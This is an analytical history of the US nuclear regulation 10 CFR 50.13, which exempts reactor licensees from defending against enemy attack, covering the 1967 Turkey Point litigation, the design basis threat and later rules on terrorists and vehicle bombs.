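# The enemy-of-the-state rule and the limits of an operator's duty to defend against foreign states

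## What the rule says and where it sits in nuclear security law

"Enemy-of-the-state rule" is the informal name for 10 CFR 50.13, a United States nuclear regulation. Under it, a company applying for a reactor licence does not have to provide measures specifically to protect against attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed American reactors until the mid-1970s, adopted the rule in September 1967, during a dispute over whether a plant planned for Turkey Point in Florida had to withstand an attack from Cuba. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC as regulator, has kept the rule.

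Private companies own most American nuclear plants and pay for the guards. A company can put up fences and train a security force, but it cannot field an air force. At some level of threat between a trespasser and an invading army, the government has to take over the defence, and 50.13 is the AEC's attempt to define that level.

A reactor is a target because of the radioactive material in it. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, a January 2014 report to Congress, identifies the controls on the chain reaction, the cooling systems and the stores of spent fuel as the things to guard. Fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops and melts unless it is cooled, so an attacker who disables the cooling can do great harm even after staff have shut the reactor down. A containment structure of steel-reinforced concrete surrounds the reactor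 to hold radioactive material in, though some escaped at Fukushima in 2011. Spent fuel is stored outside the containment, first in a pool of water and later, at many sites, in dry casks. If attackers drained the pool, the metal cladding around the fuel could catch fire. The National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2005 that a successful attack on a pool would be difficult but possible. The NRC called some of the Academy's scenarios unreasonable, and in a 2013 study of earthquake damage it estimated that fuel in a drained pool could ignite only during its first few months out of the reactor. US regulators use the term *radiological sabotage* for a deliberate act against a plant that could endanger the public through radiation.

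### The text of 10 CFR 50.13

The NRC section whose heading begins *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) is one sentence long.

The rule relieves anyone who applies for a licence to build and operate a "production or utilization facility", or for an amendment to such a licence. A utilization facility is in practice a reactor, and a production facility makes or separates nuclear material such as plutonium. Read literally, the rule does not cover a company that already holds its licence and is not asking to change it, as is true of most operators most of the time. This gap has mattered little. According to the Congressional Research Service, when the NRC first described the attackers that operators must be able to defeat, in the late 1970s, it meant the description to be consistent with the rule. Existing operators therefore got the benefit of 50.13 through that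 description.

Under 50.13, applicants do not have to provide "design features or other measures for the specific purpose of protection" against the effects of an attack. "Other measures" is broad enough to cover guards, weapons and procedures as well as walls. The word "effects" extends the relief to measures that limit the damage afterwards, as well as those that stop the attacker. But the phrase "for the specific purpose" limits the relief to measures meant specifically for that protection. A thick concrete containment, for example, would give some protection against a shell or a bomb, but applicants cannot use 50.13 to leave it out, because they have to build it anyway to hold in radioactive material after an accident. The wording also does not stop the NRC from requiring something that would blunt an enemy attack, as long as it serves another purpose too, or stop a company from doing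 more than it must.

The rule covers attacks, including sabotage, by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". It therefore applies to covert sabotage as well as bombing, and the enemy need not be a state.

Under a separate clause, applicants need not protect a plant against the "use or deployment of weapons incident to U.S. defense activities". The clause applies even if there is no enemy or attack. For example, they need not protect it against an American missile that goes astray nearby, whether in battle or during an exercise.

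The rule does not define "enemy". The word could mean only a country at war with the United States, or it could cover anyone who attacks a plant out of hostility to the country, in which case operators would have almost no duty to defend against terrorists. The NRC, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, says the rule was mainly meant to free private owners from defending against attacks that "typically could only be carried out by foreign military organizations". This reading is workable because guards can see what attackers are carrying but not who sent them. However, it departs from the text by basing the exemption on attackers' capabilities rather than their identity.

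The text of 50.13 and the NRC's reading of it can easily lead to different results. If a hostile government sent one saboteur with a rifle and a small explosive charge, he would be an enemy under the text, and an applicant would not have to take measures specifically against him. The NRC would treat him as an ordinary intruder, well within what a guard force should stop. A private group that acquired military weapons would raise the opposite problem.

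The sentence also does not say who will defend the plant instead. It does not mention the armed forces, give any agency a duty to defend the plant, or require that a defence exist before the plant starts up. Another section of Part 50 lets the government suspend licences and operate plants in war or national emergency, but that power does not oblige it to protect them. In practice, the Department of Homeland Security coordinates the government's efforts against terrorism, including attacks on nuclear plants, while the NRC sets the security requirements inside the site boundary.

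### Adequate protection and the design basis threat

Operators' duties start from the general standard of *adequate protection* of public health and safety, which US law makes a condition of any nuclear licence. Courts have held that this does not mean absolute protection. In a June 2026 proposal to rewrite its security rules, the NRC (2026) described the aim of its security programmes as "reasonable assurance", rather than certainty, that operators adequately protect the public, in accord with the common defence and security. Both standards leave some risk, and the regulator has to decide how much to allow.

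For security, the NRC makes the standard specific enough for guards to train against by defining a *design basis threat* (DBT). The DBT describes the numbers, weapons, training and tactics of the attackers that an operator's security must be able to defeat. Part 73 of the NRC's regulations outlines the threat, and classified documents give the details, such as which weapons and how much ammunition the attackers have. Part 73 actually defines two DBTs, one for radiological sabotage and one for the theft or diversion of nuclear material, but the disputes over enemy attack concern sabotage.

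Operators plan their defences around this description. A plant site has an outer buffer, then a protected area that only some employees and monitored visitors may enter, and inside that a vital area with further barriers. At least once every three years the NRC holds a *force-on-force exercise* at each plant, in which a mock adversary team tries to reach the vital area and simulate the destruction of a "target set", a group of key safety components. According to the Congressional Research Service, the NRC carried out 23 force-on-force inspections in 2012 and found deficiencies in eleven, nearly all of low significance. In one exercise, however, the mock attackers destroyed or damaged a complete target set. One year of results is too little to judge the whole industry, but it shows that the DBT is a demanding standard that guards can fail to meet.

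People have long argued over whether it is a hard enough test. Critics have said that the DBT leaves out weapons that terrorists commonly use, such as rocket-propelled grenades, and that ten security officers on duty, the minimum at a plant, are too few. The industry replied that its 65 sites employed more than 5,000 officers, or about 75 a site across all shifts, and that local, state and federal forces would help a plant whose guards were losing. So even by the industry's account, the company's guards are not expected to beat every attacker alone.

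A *beyond-DBT threat* is an attack that is stronger than the DBT or of a kind the DBT leaves out. The term does not indicate how likely the attack is. The NRC placed airliner attacks beyond the DBT in 2007, less than six years after September 11, 2001, reasoning that a private security force could not reasonably be expected to deal with them.

The airliner example also shows why it is useful to distinguish two kinds of defence. *Active defence* engages the attacker with guards, guns or even fighter aircraft. *Passive defence* relies on structures such as barriers, walls and shields. Nobody proposes that a power company should own anti-aircraft missiles, but it can build concrete barriers. Even if a company cannot fight off an airliner, that alone does not settle whether it should build a structure that could withstand one.

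### Three bands of threat

Taken together, the rules sort threats to a plant into three bands.

The operator must defend against attacks that fall within the design basis threat (DBT). It has to use its own guards and barriers to stop the attackers before they can cause a dangerous release of radiation, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order improvements if an exercise goes badly.

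In the middle band, the operator must assess or limit the effects of an attack but need not defeat it. Since 2009 the NRC has required applicants for new reactors to analyse the crash of a large commercial aircraft into the plant. They must show that the core would stay cooled or the containment intact, and that the spent fuel would stay cooled or its pool intact. Reactors that were already running did not have to meet this requirement. Under a duty the NRC first imposed by order in 2002, they must instead prepare for the loss of large areas of the plant to fire or explosion, including how to fight the fire, prevent further damage to the fuel and reduce the release. This duty is compatible with 50.13 because it covers fires and explosions whatever their cause, so a plan to meet it is not a measure "for the specific purpose" of resisting an enemy.

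The state's band covers threats that only a government could fight off, above all an attack by foreign armed forces. It also covers stopping an attack by airliner. When the NRC left aircraft out of the DBT, it said that active protection against airborne threats belonged to "other federal organizations, including the military". A single attack can therefore fall into two bands, with the military responsible for stopping the plane and the operator responsible for keeping the fuel cool if the military fails.

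The bands describe the law, but no regulation sets them out, so the borders between them can shift. The NRC can move a threat into the operator's band by rewriting the DBT, without amending 50.13. It can also enlarge the middle band, as it did after 2001. The state's band is the hardest to examine from outside because the NRC's rules bind its licensees, not the Air Force.

### The rule in 2026

The 1967 text is still in force. In July 2026, the eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, the government's continuously updated edition of Part 50, listed § 50.13 under its old heading. By then there were also two related rules.

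10 CFR Part 52 lets companies seek approval of a site or a standard reactor design before anyone commits to building a particular plant. The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts* (2007), codified at 10 CFR 52.10, carries the enemy-of-the-state exemption over to Part 52 in nearly the same words and extends it to applicants for early site permits, design certifications and design approvals. The extension had some practical effect because, if a designer need not provide for enemy attack when the NRC certifies the design, every plant that later copies the design starts without protection against it.

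The NRC published the newer Part 53 on 30 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* describes it as a third, optional path to a licence, in which applicants show that a design achieves defined safety results instead of following requirements written for large water-cooled reactors. Its equivalent of the rule, § 53.110, has the same two clauses in the eCFR text, on enemies and on US defence activities, but begins with the word "Licensees". A company already running a plant under Part 53 can therefore claim the exemption directly, while one under Part 50 has to rely on the NRC's practice.

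Part 53 also partly clarifies "other person". It defines a person to include individuals, corporations, groups and foreign governments, so at least in this part of the regulations, a lone attacker could count as an enemy. The NRC could also have defined "enemy" in Part 53, 59 years after the AEC first used the word, but it did not.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to carry out a wholesale revision of its regulations. In July 2026 the agency published a proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which is 553 pages long according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026). The proposal would leave 50.13 unchanged, since its amendments to Part 50 go from § 50.10 directly to § 50.33. The NRC does not mention 50.13 or 52.10 in its account of how the changes would affect existing licences and approvals. The proposal would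 add definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to Part 50, but these terms concern reactor safety analysis and are distinct from the DBT.

More is changing in what operators themselves must do. The June 2026 security proposal would replace many detailed requirements in Part 73 with criteria based on performance and risk. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal, which also loosens drug-testing rules, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The middle band may also shrink. In April 2026 the NRC (2026) finalized an expiry clause for the aircraft impact rule. It had proposed the clause in response to another presidential order, on cutting energy regulation. According to Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026), the requirement will lapse on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC, after public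 comment on costs and benefits, extends it by up to five years.

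## Turkey Point and the threat from Cuba, 1966 to 1968

Early in 1966 the electricity company Florida Power & Light applied to the AEC for permission to build two nuclear reactors at Turkey Point, on the western shore of Biscayne Bay. The company owned 1,900 acres of uninhabited swamp there, about 25 miles south of Miami, and planned to put conventional generators on the same land. Cuba was a short flight away, and a little over three years had passed since the missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet nuclear weapons on the island. Most of what is known about the dispute that followed comes from the D.C. Circuit ruling that ended it, *Paul Siegel, Petitioner, v. Atomic Energy Commission and United States of America* (1968).

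The AEC was not neutral, because Congress had made it responsible in 1954 for both promoting the nuclear power industry and regulating it, as Walker (1992) explains in *Containing the Atom*, a history of that regulation. Power companies were ordering reactors at a pace nobody had foreseen, and their orders in 1967 set a record that still stood in 1971. Any new duty the AEC placed on Florida Power & Light would probably have applied to the other plants too.

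An application for a reactor went first to the AEC's staff and then to a group of independent experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. A licensing board of one hearing examiner and two technical experts then held a public hearing on whether to allow construction. The AEC told the Turkey Point board to consider, among other things, whether building the plant would harm "the common defense and security" or the "health and safety of the public". Both phrases come from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and the outcome of the case depended on whether they covered an attack by a foreign enemy.

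### Siegel's intervention

Paul Siegel, who lived in Miami, asked to join the hearing as an intervenor, an outside party who may question witnesses. Deinken calls him an attorney in *Malevolent Acts and Nuclear Power*, a law review note from the mid-1970s. Siegel later argued his own case in court. He told the AEC that someone might deliberately damage the reactors, for instance by bombing them from Cuba. He thought Turkey Point needed special attention because Cuba was close and had a Communist government and, in his view, an unstable leader.

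His strongest argument was that the probability of an attack should be judged over the period from 1970 through 2011, when he expected the reactors to be running, rather than "in the context of the world situation existing in the year 1967." Nobody in 1967 could say who would govern Cuba in 1990 or what weapons they would have, even if it was reasonable to think a Cuban air raid on Florida very unlikely at the time because the United States would have retaliated. Small risks also add up over the years. A hypothetical one-in-a-thousand chance each year comes to about 4 percent over those 42 years.

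The AEC could order changes to a running plant if the threat grew, so it could have replied that it did not need to settle everything in 1967. That reply works for guards and fences, but much less well for the thickness of a concrete wall, and not at all for the choice of site. Siegel's argument had a different weakness. The further ahead a regulator has to plan, the less it can know about the weapons a plant might face. Both the AEC and the court would use the long life of a reactor against him.

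On 10 February 1967 the board heard lengthy argument over whether enemy attack was relevant to the hearing. It admitted Siegel to the proceeding, but on 14 February it certified the question to the AEC, asking the agency's commissioners to decide it. They replied six days later that the AEC had an established practice of not requiring special features against enemy attack and was proposing to make it a regulation. They told the board not to consider the subject.

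The AEC commissioners approved the proposed rule on 9 February, the day before the board heard argument, and published it on 11 February, so they did not write it in response to the board's question. They may still have written it because of Siegel, who had already asked to intervene, and Deinken thinks the case did prompt the rule. The AEC said it was only writing down what it had always done. Both could be true, since an agency has little reason to write down a practice until someone challenges it.

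The hearing ran from 28 February to 3 March, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Turkey Point Nuclear Generating Units No. 3 and No. 4* (1968), a letter to the AEC's chairman. Siegel apparently brought no witnesses or evidence and tried to make his case by cross-examining other people's witnesses. The board sustained objections to his questions about enemy attack. It then approved the construction permits and stated that it had not considered enemy action.

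The board was much more demanding about accidents. Florida Power & Light had to be able to keep a zone around the reactors clear, but it did not own all the land in that zone, and the board doubted that it could control access to the rest. The company later redrew the zone to include only its own land and the waters of the bay. Because this brought the boundary closer, it also proposed filters inside each containment to remove radioactive iodine after an accident. The committee's letter explains the reasoning in some detail, including the radiation dose that a person's thyroid would receive at the nearest boundary. A bomb could have caused the same kind of release, but questions about bombs were not allowed at the hearing.

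Siegel also tried to stop the rule itself. On 10 March, a week after the hearing ended, he wrote to the AEC to express his doubts and request a formal public hearing on the proposal. The AEC refused in April but offered him a meeting with its Director of Regulation, which he did not take up. By then it had already applied the policy in his case, while the proposed rule was still open for public comment. This was awkward but not necessarily improper, because the AEC claimed to be following its existing practice, not the proposed rule.

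### The AEC's three reasons

The commissioners rejected Siegel's objections to the permits on 4 August 1967. They found nothing in the Atomic Energy Act or its history to suggest that Congress had been thinking of enemy attack, and they added three practical reasons for leaving it out:

- Nobody, and least of all a civilian company, could accurately predict how an enemy would attack or design a plant to withstand it.
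- By settled tradition the country looked to its armed forces to deal with enemy attack, so that all citizens shared the burden.
- Much of the relevant information was secret or otherwise unavailable, and it was undesirable to discuss the rest in public hearings.

The AEC adopted the rule on 19 September, and it took effect on 26 October. In the accompanying notice, the commissioners relied mostly on the first two reasons. They wrote that it was "simply not practicable" to design reactors to withstand the "full range" of modern weapons, and that the country had to rely on its armed forces and internal security agencies as the basic safeguard. They argued that other structures vital to the economy were in the same position as reactors, and that the risk of enemy attack on any of them was "shared by the nation as a whole".

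They also pointed out that reactors already had thick containments and rapid shutdown systems. These were meant for accidents, but the AEC thought they could also help in an attack.

### The appeals court's ruling

Siegel challenged both the construction permits and the new regulation in the federal appeals court in Washington. The court heard the two cases together and ruled against him in both on 6 August 1968. Judge McGowan, writing for the three judges, treated both as depending on whether the AEC had the power to leave enemy attack out of its licensing decisions.

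The court started from the fact that there was hardly any civilian nuclear industry in 1954, when Congress gave the AEC unusually wide authority to work out what the Act's general standards required. Siegel therefore had to show that Congress had ordered the AEC to consider enemy attack, not just that considering it would be wise.

The judges thought the wording of the Act supported the opposite reading. They thought Congress used "common defense and security" to mean keeping the new industry from using up nuclear material the military needed, preventing companies from losing material or letting others divert it, and keeping both material and classified information from disloyal people. They took "health and safety of the public" to refer to the danger that industrial accidents posed to workers and neighbours.

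This is a narrow reading of broad words, since in ordinary English a cloud of radioactive material over Miami is a threat to public health whether a broken pipe or a bomb releases it. The court reasoned that Congress expected an applicant to prove that its plant was secure against the company's "own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever a foreign enemy might be able to do "in 1984". Siegel had argued that the AEC should consider future threats because a reactor operates for so long, but the court concluded that this long life made it impossible for an applicant to predict them.

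The court's division also leaves unclear how to classify an armed group with no government behind it. Such a group is not a careless company, and on the most natural reading it is not a foreign enemy either. Siegel had complained about Cuba, so the judges did not have to decide the question.

The judges also worried about the consequences of ruling for him. If the AEC could not exclude enemy attack, they reasoned, every applicant would have to prove that its plant was safe "now and throughout its entire life" against the various attacks foreign enemies might make. The AEC had in effect decided that such a burden would "stifle utterly" the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and the judges did not think that decision conflicted with the purposes of an Act meant to create a civilian industry.

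That would have been an impossible burden, but it was not the only alternative. The AEC could have required a company to show that its plant would survive a few specified weapons, or told its own staff to consider Cuba when they judged the site. The opinion does not discuss these intermediate options or estimate what any level of protection would have cost. But because the AEC had such wide discretion, the judges only had to decide whether its policy was defensible, not whether it was the best one.

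The AEC, which made this judgment, was also in charge of promoting nuclear power. Walker recounts that by the early 1970s opponents of the industry were comparing this arrangement to a fox guarding a hen house. Congress had ended it by 1975, giving the NRC only the job of regulating. The AEC's two roles are a reason to examine its arguments about enemy attack more closely than the court did, though they do not prove that the agency was wrong.

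Siegel also drew an argument about Congress's intent from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which set up private insurance and government indemnities for people hurt in a reactor accident. The Act excluded claims arising from an act of war, but a congressional committee had written that it expected the scheme to cover a single act of sabotage that could be shown not to be an act of war. Siegel inferred that Congress had hostile acts in mind when it thought about reactor safety. The D.C. Circuit called this "very slender support". That seems right for a Cuban bombing raid, which would probably have counted as war. The argument is better for covert sabotage, but even there, a decision to compensate victims does not determine what a regulator should require before it issues a licence.

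The court also rejected Siegel's procedural complaints. Because enemy attack was irrelevant, he had no right to cross-examine anyone about it. The court also held that the Atomic Energy Act did not require a formal hearing with sworn evidence before the AEC made a rule, so the chance to submit written comments on the regulation was enough.

### Does impracticability cover every weapon?

The AEC was plainly right about the most severe attacks. No power company could build a reactor to survive a direct hit from a nuclear warhead, or keep up with decades of improvement in conventional bombs. Even Deinken, who thought the AEC far too relaxed about sabotage and theft, excluded a massive attack by another country's armed forces from the argument.

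But the "full range" of modern weapons also includes rifles, mortars and small explosive charges. A company's inability to defend against everything does not justify excusing it from defending against anything, yet the exemption in the rule has no lower limit. Deinken complained that the AEC was still arguing in 1974 as if protecting a plant would mean turning it into an armed camp, when subtler attacks were more likely and designers could do something about them.

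Some of the measures Deinken had in mind were cheap. A 1973 industry standard advised designers to minimize openings into buildings, avoid landscaping that would hide an intruder, and think about where they ran the pipes and cables that safety systems depend on. All of this is easiest before construction starts. Yet the AEC did not ask for a security plan until a company applied for its operating licence, when the plant was nearly finished. By then, delay could cost the company $1 million to $5 million a month, and the AEC rarely refused an operating licence once it had permitted construction. The Turkey Point hearing was about construction permits, so it was the right time to raise anything that would have changed the design.

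The AEC's point about prediction is also weaker than it looks. Nobody can predict when an earthquake will happen, but experts could still design reactors for one by agreeing on the largest that was credible. Walker devotes a chapter to the AEC's struggles during the 1960s over how strong an earthquake reactors in California should withstand.

Unlike an earthquake, an enemy can study a plant's defenses before attacking. If engineers design a wall to withstand one size of bomb, he can bring a bigger one. Still, a stronger wall requires a better aircraft or a more accurate weapon, which fewer attackers will have. A regulator could choose a level of attack, require companies to defend against it, and leave anything greater to the government. The NRC's design basis threat does roughly this, which suggests that the problem was difficult but not intractable.

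The best defence of a blanket exclusion is that it was easy to apply. If a board had let Siegel ask about mortars, he could have asked about bombers next, and the board would have had no obvious place to stop him. A hearing examiner and two technical experts were in no position to judge Cuban military strategy. This is a good argument for the AEC setting the limit itself, in a rule that binds the boards, but not for requiring no defence at all against foreign states.

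### Who shares the risk?

The AEC combined two claims here, one about the cost of defence and one about the harm. The claim about cost is convincing. Taxpayers pay for the air force, and it would be odd to make one power company's customers pay for air defences over southern Florida when an enemy bomber would threaten everybody there.

In 1957 the AEC estimated that a catastrophic accident at a fairly small reactor could kill 3,400 people, injure 40,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. *Accidents and Bookies*, an article about a later constitutional challenge to the Price-Anderson Act, reports these figures. Deinken cites a draft AEC study from August 1974 that gave figures of 2,300 deaths, 4,600 injuries and up to $6 billion of damage. Both estimates were for accidents, but Deinken argued that successful sabotage could be as bad as the worst accident. Most of the people killed or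 injured would be those living near the plant or downwind of it.

The nation could share that loss by compensating the victims afterwards, but in 1967 it had made little provision to do so. As *Accidents and Bookies* explains, the Price-Anderson Act capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, of which the federal government guaranteed $500 million. The cap was 8 percent of the property damage in the 1957 estimate. Because the Act excluded acts of war, victims of a Cuban bombing raid might have had no claim under it. Congress had not promised to compensate them, though it could have voted to do so after the attack.

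The AEC had a fair point about consistency. The government did not make the owners of dams or chemical works prove that their facilities could survive an air raid, although bombing a dam could drown the people below it. To justify singling out reactors, Siegel could have argued that a reactor holds radioactive material that can make land dangerous for years, while bombing a coal-fired power station mostly causes a power cut. But this is a difference of degree, and it may not justify treating reactors differently from a large dam.

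The choice of site is the most awkward case for the AEC. Siegel objected partly because Turkey Point was close to Cuba, and a plant can be moved without anyone guessing which weapons an enemy will have in 20 years. Moving it would not have protected it from Soviet missiles, which could reach any site in the country, but might have helped a good deal against a small air force with short-range aircraft. Whether or not the commissioners meant to rule out this precaution in 1967, a licensing board did so in 1974. In a case that Deinken cites, the board read the rule as excluding enemy attack from any judgment of whether a plant was suitable.

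### Secret information and public hearings

The AEC's third reason is the easiest to accept, within limits. If Siegel had been allowed to cross-examine engineers about which bomb would break the containment and where it should land, the transcript would have helped anyone planning an attack. Military estimates of Cuba's air force were presumably classified, so a board could hardly have read them out in public.

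But this is a reason to keep the subject out of a public hearing, not out of the decision. The AEC could have studied the threat in private and then told Florida Power & Light what to build. Few agencies were better equipped to do so. As Walker notes, the AEC spent most of its attention and resources on making nuclear weapons and promoting civilian nuclear power, so it had people who were used to handling secrets and understood what weapons do. The NRC now does something similar when it keeps the details of the design basis threat classified but still holds operators to them.

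Secrecy is also hard to reconcile with the claim that enemy attack was unpredictable. If useful information existed but was classified, someone in the government could make at least a rough prediction, even if a power company could not.

A private review would have had a serious drawback, because no one outside the government, including Siegel, could have checked it. He might have received only an assurance that the AEC had thought about Cuba, though even that would have been more than he got. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires agencies to examine the environmental effects of their major decisions, and Deinken later doubted that secrecy could excuse the AEC from studying hostile acts under it. Siegel could not use that law because his case ended in 1968.

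### Protection designed for accidents

The remark about containment was more modest than the three reasons, and it is partly true, because a containment makes a plant a much harder target. An attacker who wanted to release much radioactivity by blowing a hole in the reactor building would have to get through massive walls of steel and concrete. Deinken accepted that inner shields and water sprays would then hold back some of the material.

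However, engineers had chosen those walls with accidents in mind, and an attacker could avoid them by targeting the cooling systems or the spent fuel pool. A 1968 AEC study, which considered only a saboteur working alone, was reassuring because that person would have to disable many components at the same time, which would take careful planning and a lot of technical skill. Several people could disable more at once, and a bombing raid might disable enough of them by luck.

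The remark also undercuts the claim that protection was impracticable. If a wall built for accidents gives some protection against bombs, then a thicker wall, or a second set of cooling pipes on the far side of the building, would give more. The AEC might have concluded that the extra protection was not worth the money, but its September 1967 notice did not compare the costs and benefits.

### Whether anyone defends the plants

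The D.C. Circuit ruled that the AEC could leave enemy attack out of its licensing decisions. It did not find that an attack was unlikely, that the Turkey Point reactors would survive one, or that the armed forces had any plan to protect them. The judges did not need to answer these questions to decide the case, and Siegel had no chance to present evidence on them to the board.

The AEC held its two kinds of safeguard to different standards. Before Florida Power & Light could rely on iodine filters, independent experts checked how the filters would work in an accident and how the company would test them. The AEC called the country's defence forces the basic safeguard against an enemy, but nobody had to show that those forces could stop an aircraft on its way to Turkey Point. The United States may well have been watching Cuba closely in 1967, but the licensing process gave no one a reason to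 ask whether its air defences were enough.

A decade later, Morgan Huntington, a Maryland resident, did ask a similar question. In April 1979 Huntington wrote to the National Security Council, which advises the president, about the danger of missiles fired at nuclear plants from submarines. Huntington asked what the loss of several plants would do to the country's defences and whether the government had plans to evacuate 75 million people. The council passed the letter to the Department of Energy, which passed it to the NRC. Miller (1979), an NRC official responsible for reactor safeguards, told the department in June that the questions fell outside the agency's authority. Miller explained that the NRC did not consider "national strategic threats" when it licensed plants and could offer only some information about emergency plans and security at the sites.

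The NRC's answer was correct under the 1967 rule, but it left no agency dealing with Huntington's question. The National Security Council, which was much closer to the armed forces, had already sent the question elsewhere. Still, one letter is weak evidence about the country's defences. Huntington's claims were alarmist, and the military would not have described its plans to a member of the public anyway.

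## Saboteurs and truck bombs, 1972 to 1994

When Huntington wrote about submarines in 1979, the NRC already required operators to defend their plants against armed terrorists. The 1967 rule mentions sabotage and applies to an enemy who is a foreign government "or other person", so a power company could argue that defending against terrorists hostile to the United States was also the government's responsibility. For a while the AEC interpreted the exemption even more broadly.

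### Hijackers and a widening exemption

In November 1972 three hijackers seized an airliner, made the pilot circle the atomic site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and threatened to crash into it unless they got what they wanted. Oak Ridge enriched uranium and was not a power plant. The AEC said that a crash could not have caused an atomic explosion and might have released only a little radiation, but the plant still suspended operations. Deinken also describes a teenager who threatened Orlando, Florida, with nuclear destruction unless it paid him $1 million, and backed up the threat with a detailed drawing of a bomb. The city had decided to pay before the AEC worked out that he could not have had any nuclear material.

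Nobody was hurt in either case. Unlike the attackers the AEC had discussed in 1967, these had no army or government behind them, and air defences over Florida would not stop a few people with rifles who drove up to a plant's fence.

Until 1973 the AEC did not require operators to protect against a determined group of professional saboteurs, according to *Experience in implementing regulatory requirements to protect against industrial sabotage*, a 1978 conference paper from the Washington firm KMC. *AEC experience applying strengthened physical protection requirements* records that in November 1973 the AEC issued new rules against the theft of nuclear material and the "industrial sabotage" of plants. Its definition of industrial sabotage left out attacks by an enemy of the United States, which 50.13 already excused operators from defending against. The required protection consisted of measures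 such as fences, locks and alarms, which a company could add to a finished building.

On 25 April 1974, an AEC appeal board ruled on Consolidated Edison's Indian Point plant, near New York City. According to Deinken, the board read 50.13 to mean that a plant's design did not have to account for malevolent attacks, whatever the attacker's allegiance or motive. That reading is hard to defend because it treats every attacker as an enemy of the United States, which makes the word "enemy" in the rule unnecessary.

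The next day the AEC released a study it had commissioned from outside scientists. They found the AEC's safeguards "entirely inadequate" against theft by terrorists who might build a bomb. They were mainly concerned about stolen material rather than damaged reactors, but they based their warning on terrorist groups' growing skills, money and weapons, which would be just as useful to saboteurs.

Deinken argued that the AEC had stretched a court ruling about enemy attack to cover all attackers. Congress had also changed the law since that ruling. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which created the NRC, made one of its offices responsible for providing safeguards against "threats, thefts, and sabotage". Congress did not limit this to industrial sabotage, and a Senate committee had discussed terrorists when considering the bill. Deinken concluded that the new agency had to consider malevolent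 acts, though the Act did not specify how strong an attacker a plant should withstand or when in the licensing process the NRC should assess this.

Deinken also drew on a 1971 environmental law decision, which held that the AEC could not treat a harm as dealt with just because another agency was responsible for it. By the same logic, Deinken argued, the AEC could not disregard the effects of an attack just because the military would handle it. This argument affected what the AEC had to study before issuing a licence, not what an operator had to build.

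### The first design basis threat

Security at the plants was poor. In April 1977 the General Accounting Office (GAO), the congressional audit agency, reported that some guards started work after as little as four hours' training and that as many as 48 percent left within a year. One site relied mainly on an eight-foot fence topped with barbed wire. Studies for the NRC had concluded that plants could not stop several armed saboteurs who knew the layout. GAO's testimony the following month, *Nuclear Powerplant Security* (1977), blamed differences in security between plants largely on the NRC, which had never told companies the minimum threat to prepare for.

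The NRC had just done so, issuing the first DBT rule in February 1977. It acted "wholly of its own accord", Judge Hall (2009) wrote in a later appeals court ruling, *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The attackers in the rule were individuals or groups with hand-held weapons and possibly inside information. *Tougher security at N-plants* (1977), a report from Washington in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, describes them as "several" dedicated terrorists with military training and automatic weapons. Operators had to hire more guards, who could shoot to kill if necessary, and install surveillance equipment. A senior official put the cost at about $2 million for each of 69 licensed or planned plants and said the NRC would shut down any plant that did not comply.

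"Several" was vague, but Hirsch, Lochbaum and Lyman (2003), in *The NRC's Dirty Little Secret*, put the number at no more than three attackers, acting as one team with the help of at most one insider. All three worked for groups critical of the NRC, and they thought this number far too low. They also reported that mock attackers had beaten the guards at nearly half the plants where the NRC tested security before September 2001, though the plants usually had six months' notice of the date. The 1977 rule had again required operators to defend against terrorists, but many apparently could not stop even a small group.

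The NRC did not need to repeal 50.13 to do this. The 1977 rule still dealt with "industrial sabotage", a term the AEC had defined to exclude enemies of the United States, so the two rules formally covered different attackers. They overlapped in practice, because a guard hired to stop a domestic terrorist would also have to stop a foreign agent armed the same way. But resisting an enemy was not the guards' specific purpose, so 50.13 did not excuse companies from hiring them. The ruling against Siegel also did not stop the agency from requiring protection against other attackers.

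The Indian Point reading was much harder to maintain, because if 50.13 covered every malevolent attacker, the NRC would have had no attackers to include in a design basis threat.

### Two events in February 1993

The 1977 design basis threat (DBT) assumed that attackers would come on foot. The NRC had considered requiring vehicle barriers in the mid-1970s and decided against it. In 1986 it accepted that a car or truck could get through a chain-link fence but thought armed guards would respond quickly enough to limit what the intruders could do. In 1988, after vehicle bombings in the Middle East, it consulted the National Security Council and again left the DBT unchanged, though it told operators to prepare contingency plans in case a threat arose. It rejected a petition on truck bombs in June 1991, partly because there had been only one such attack in the United States, in 1970, and none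 on a nuclear site anywhere.

On 7 February 1993 someone forced a vehicle into the protected area at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 26 February a van bomb equivalent to 500 to 1,500 pounds of TNT exploded at the World Trade Center in New York. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Protection Against Malevolent Use of Vehicles at Nuclear Power Plants* (1994) explains how these two events changed the agency's position.

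The intrusion showed that a vehicle could help attackers in ways the 1986 analysis had not covered. The NRC thought this was reason enough for barriers, even without the bombing.

The bombing removed most of the reasons for the 1991 refusal. Conspirators with ties to Middle Eastern extremists had organized the attack inside the United States and built the bomb undetected from materials they could buy openly. The attack also weakened the case for contingency plans, which are useful only if somebody notices the threat in time. The NRC now believed that a vehicle bomb could appear without warning, although it still had no sign that anyone planned to use one against a nuclear plant.

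### What operators had to build

The final rule of August 1994 added two threats to the DBT, a four-wheel-drive vehicle carrying attackers and their hand-carried equipment close to a plant's vital areas and a four-wheel-drive vehicle bomb. Operators had to protect against each, but not both at once. The NRC set the bomb's characteristics after examining several hundred vehicle bombings worldwide over roughly a decade, and gave operators the details in a restricted document.

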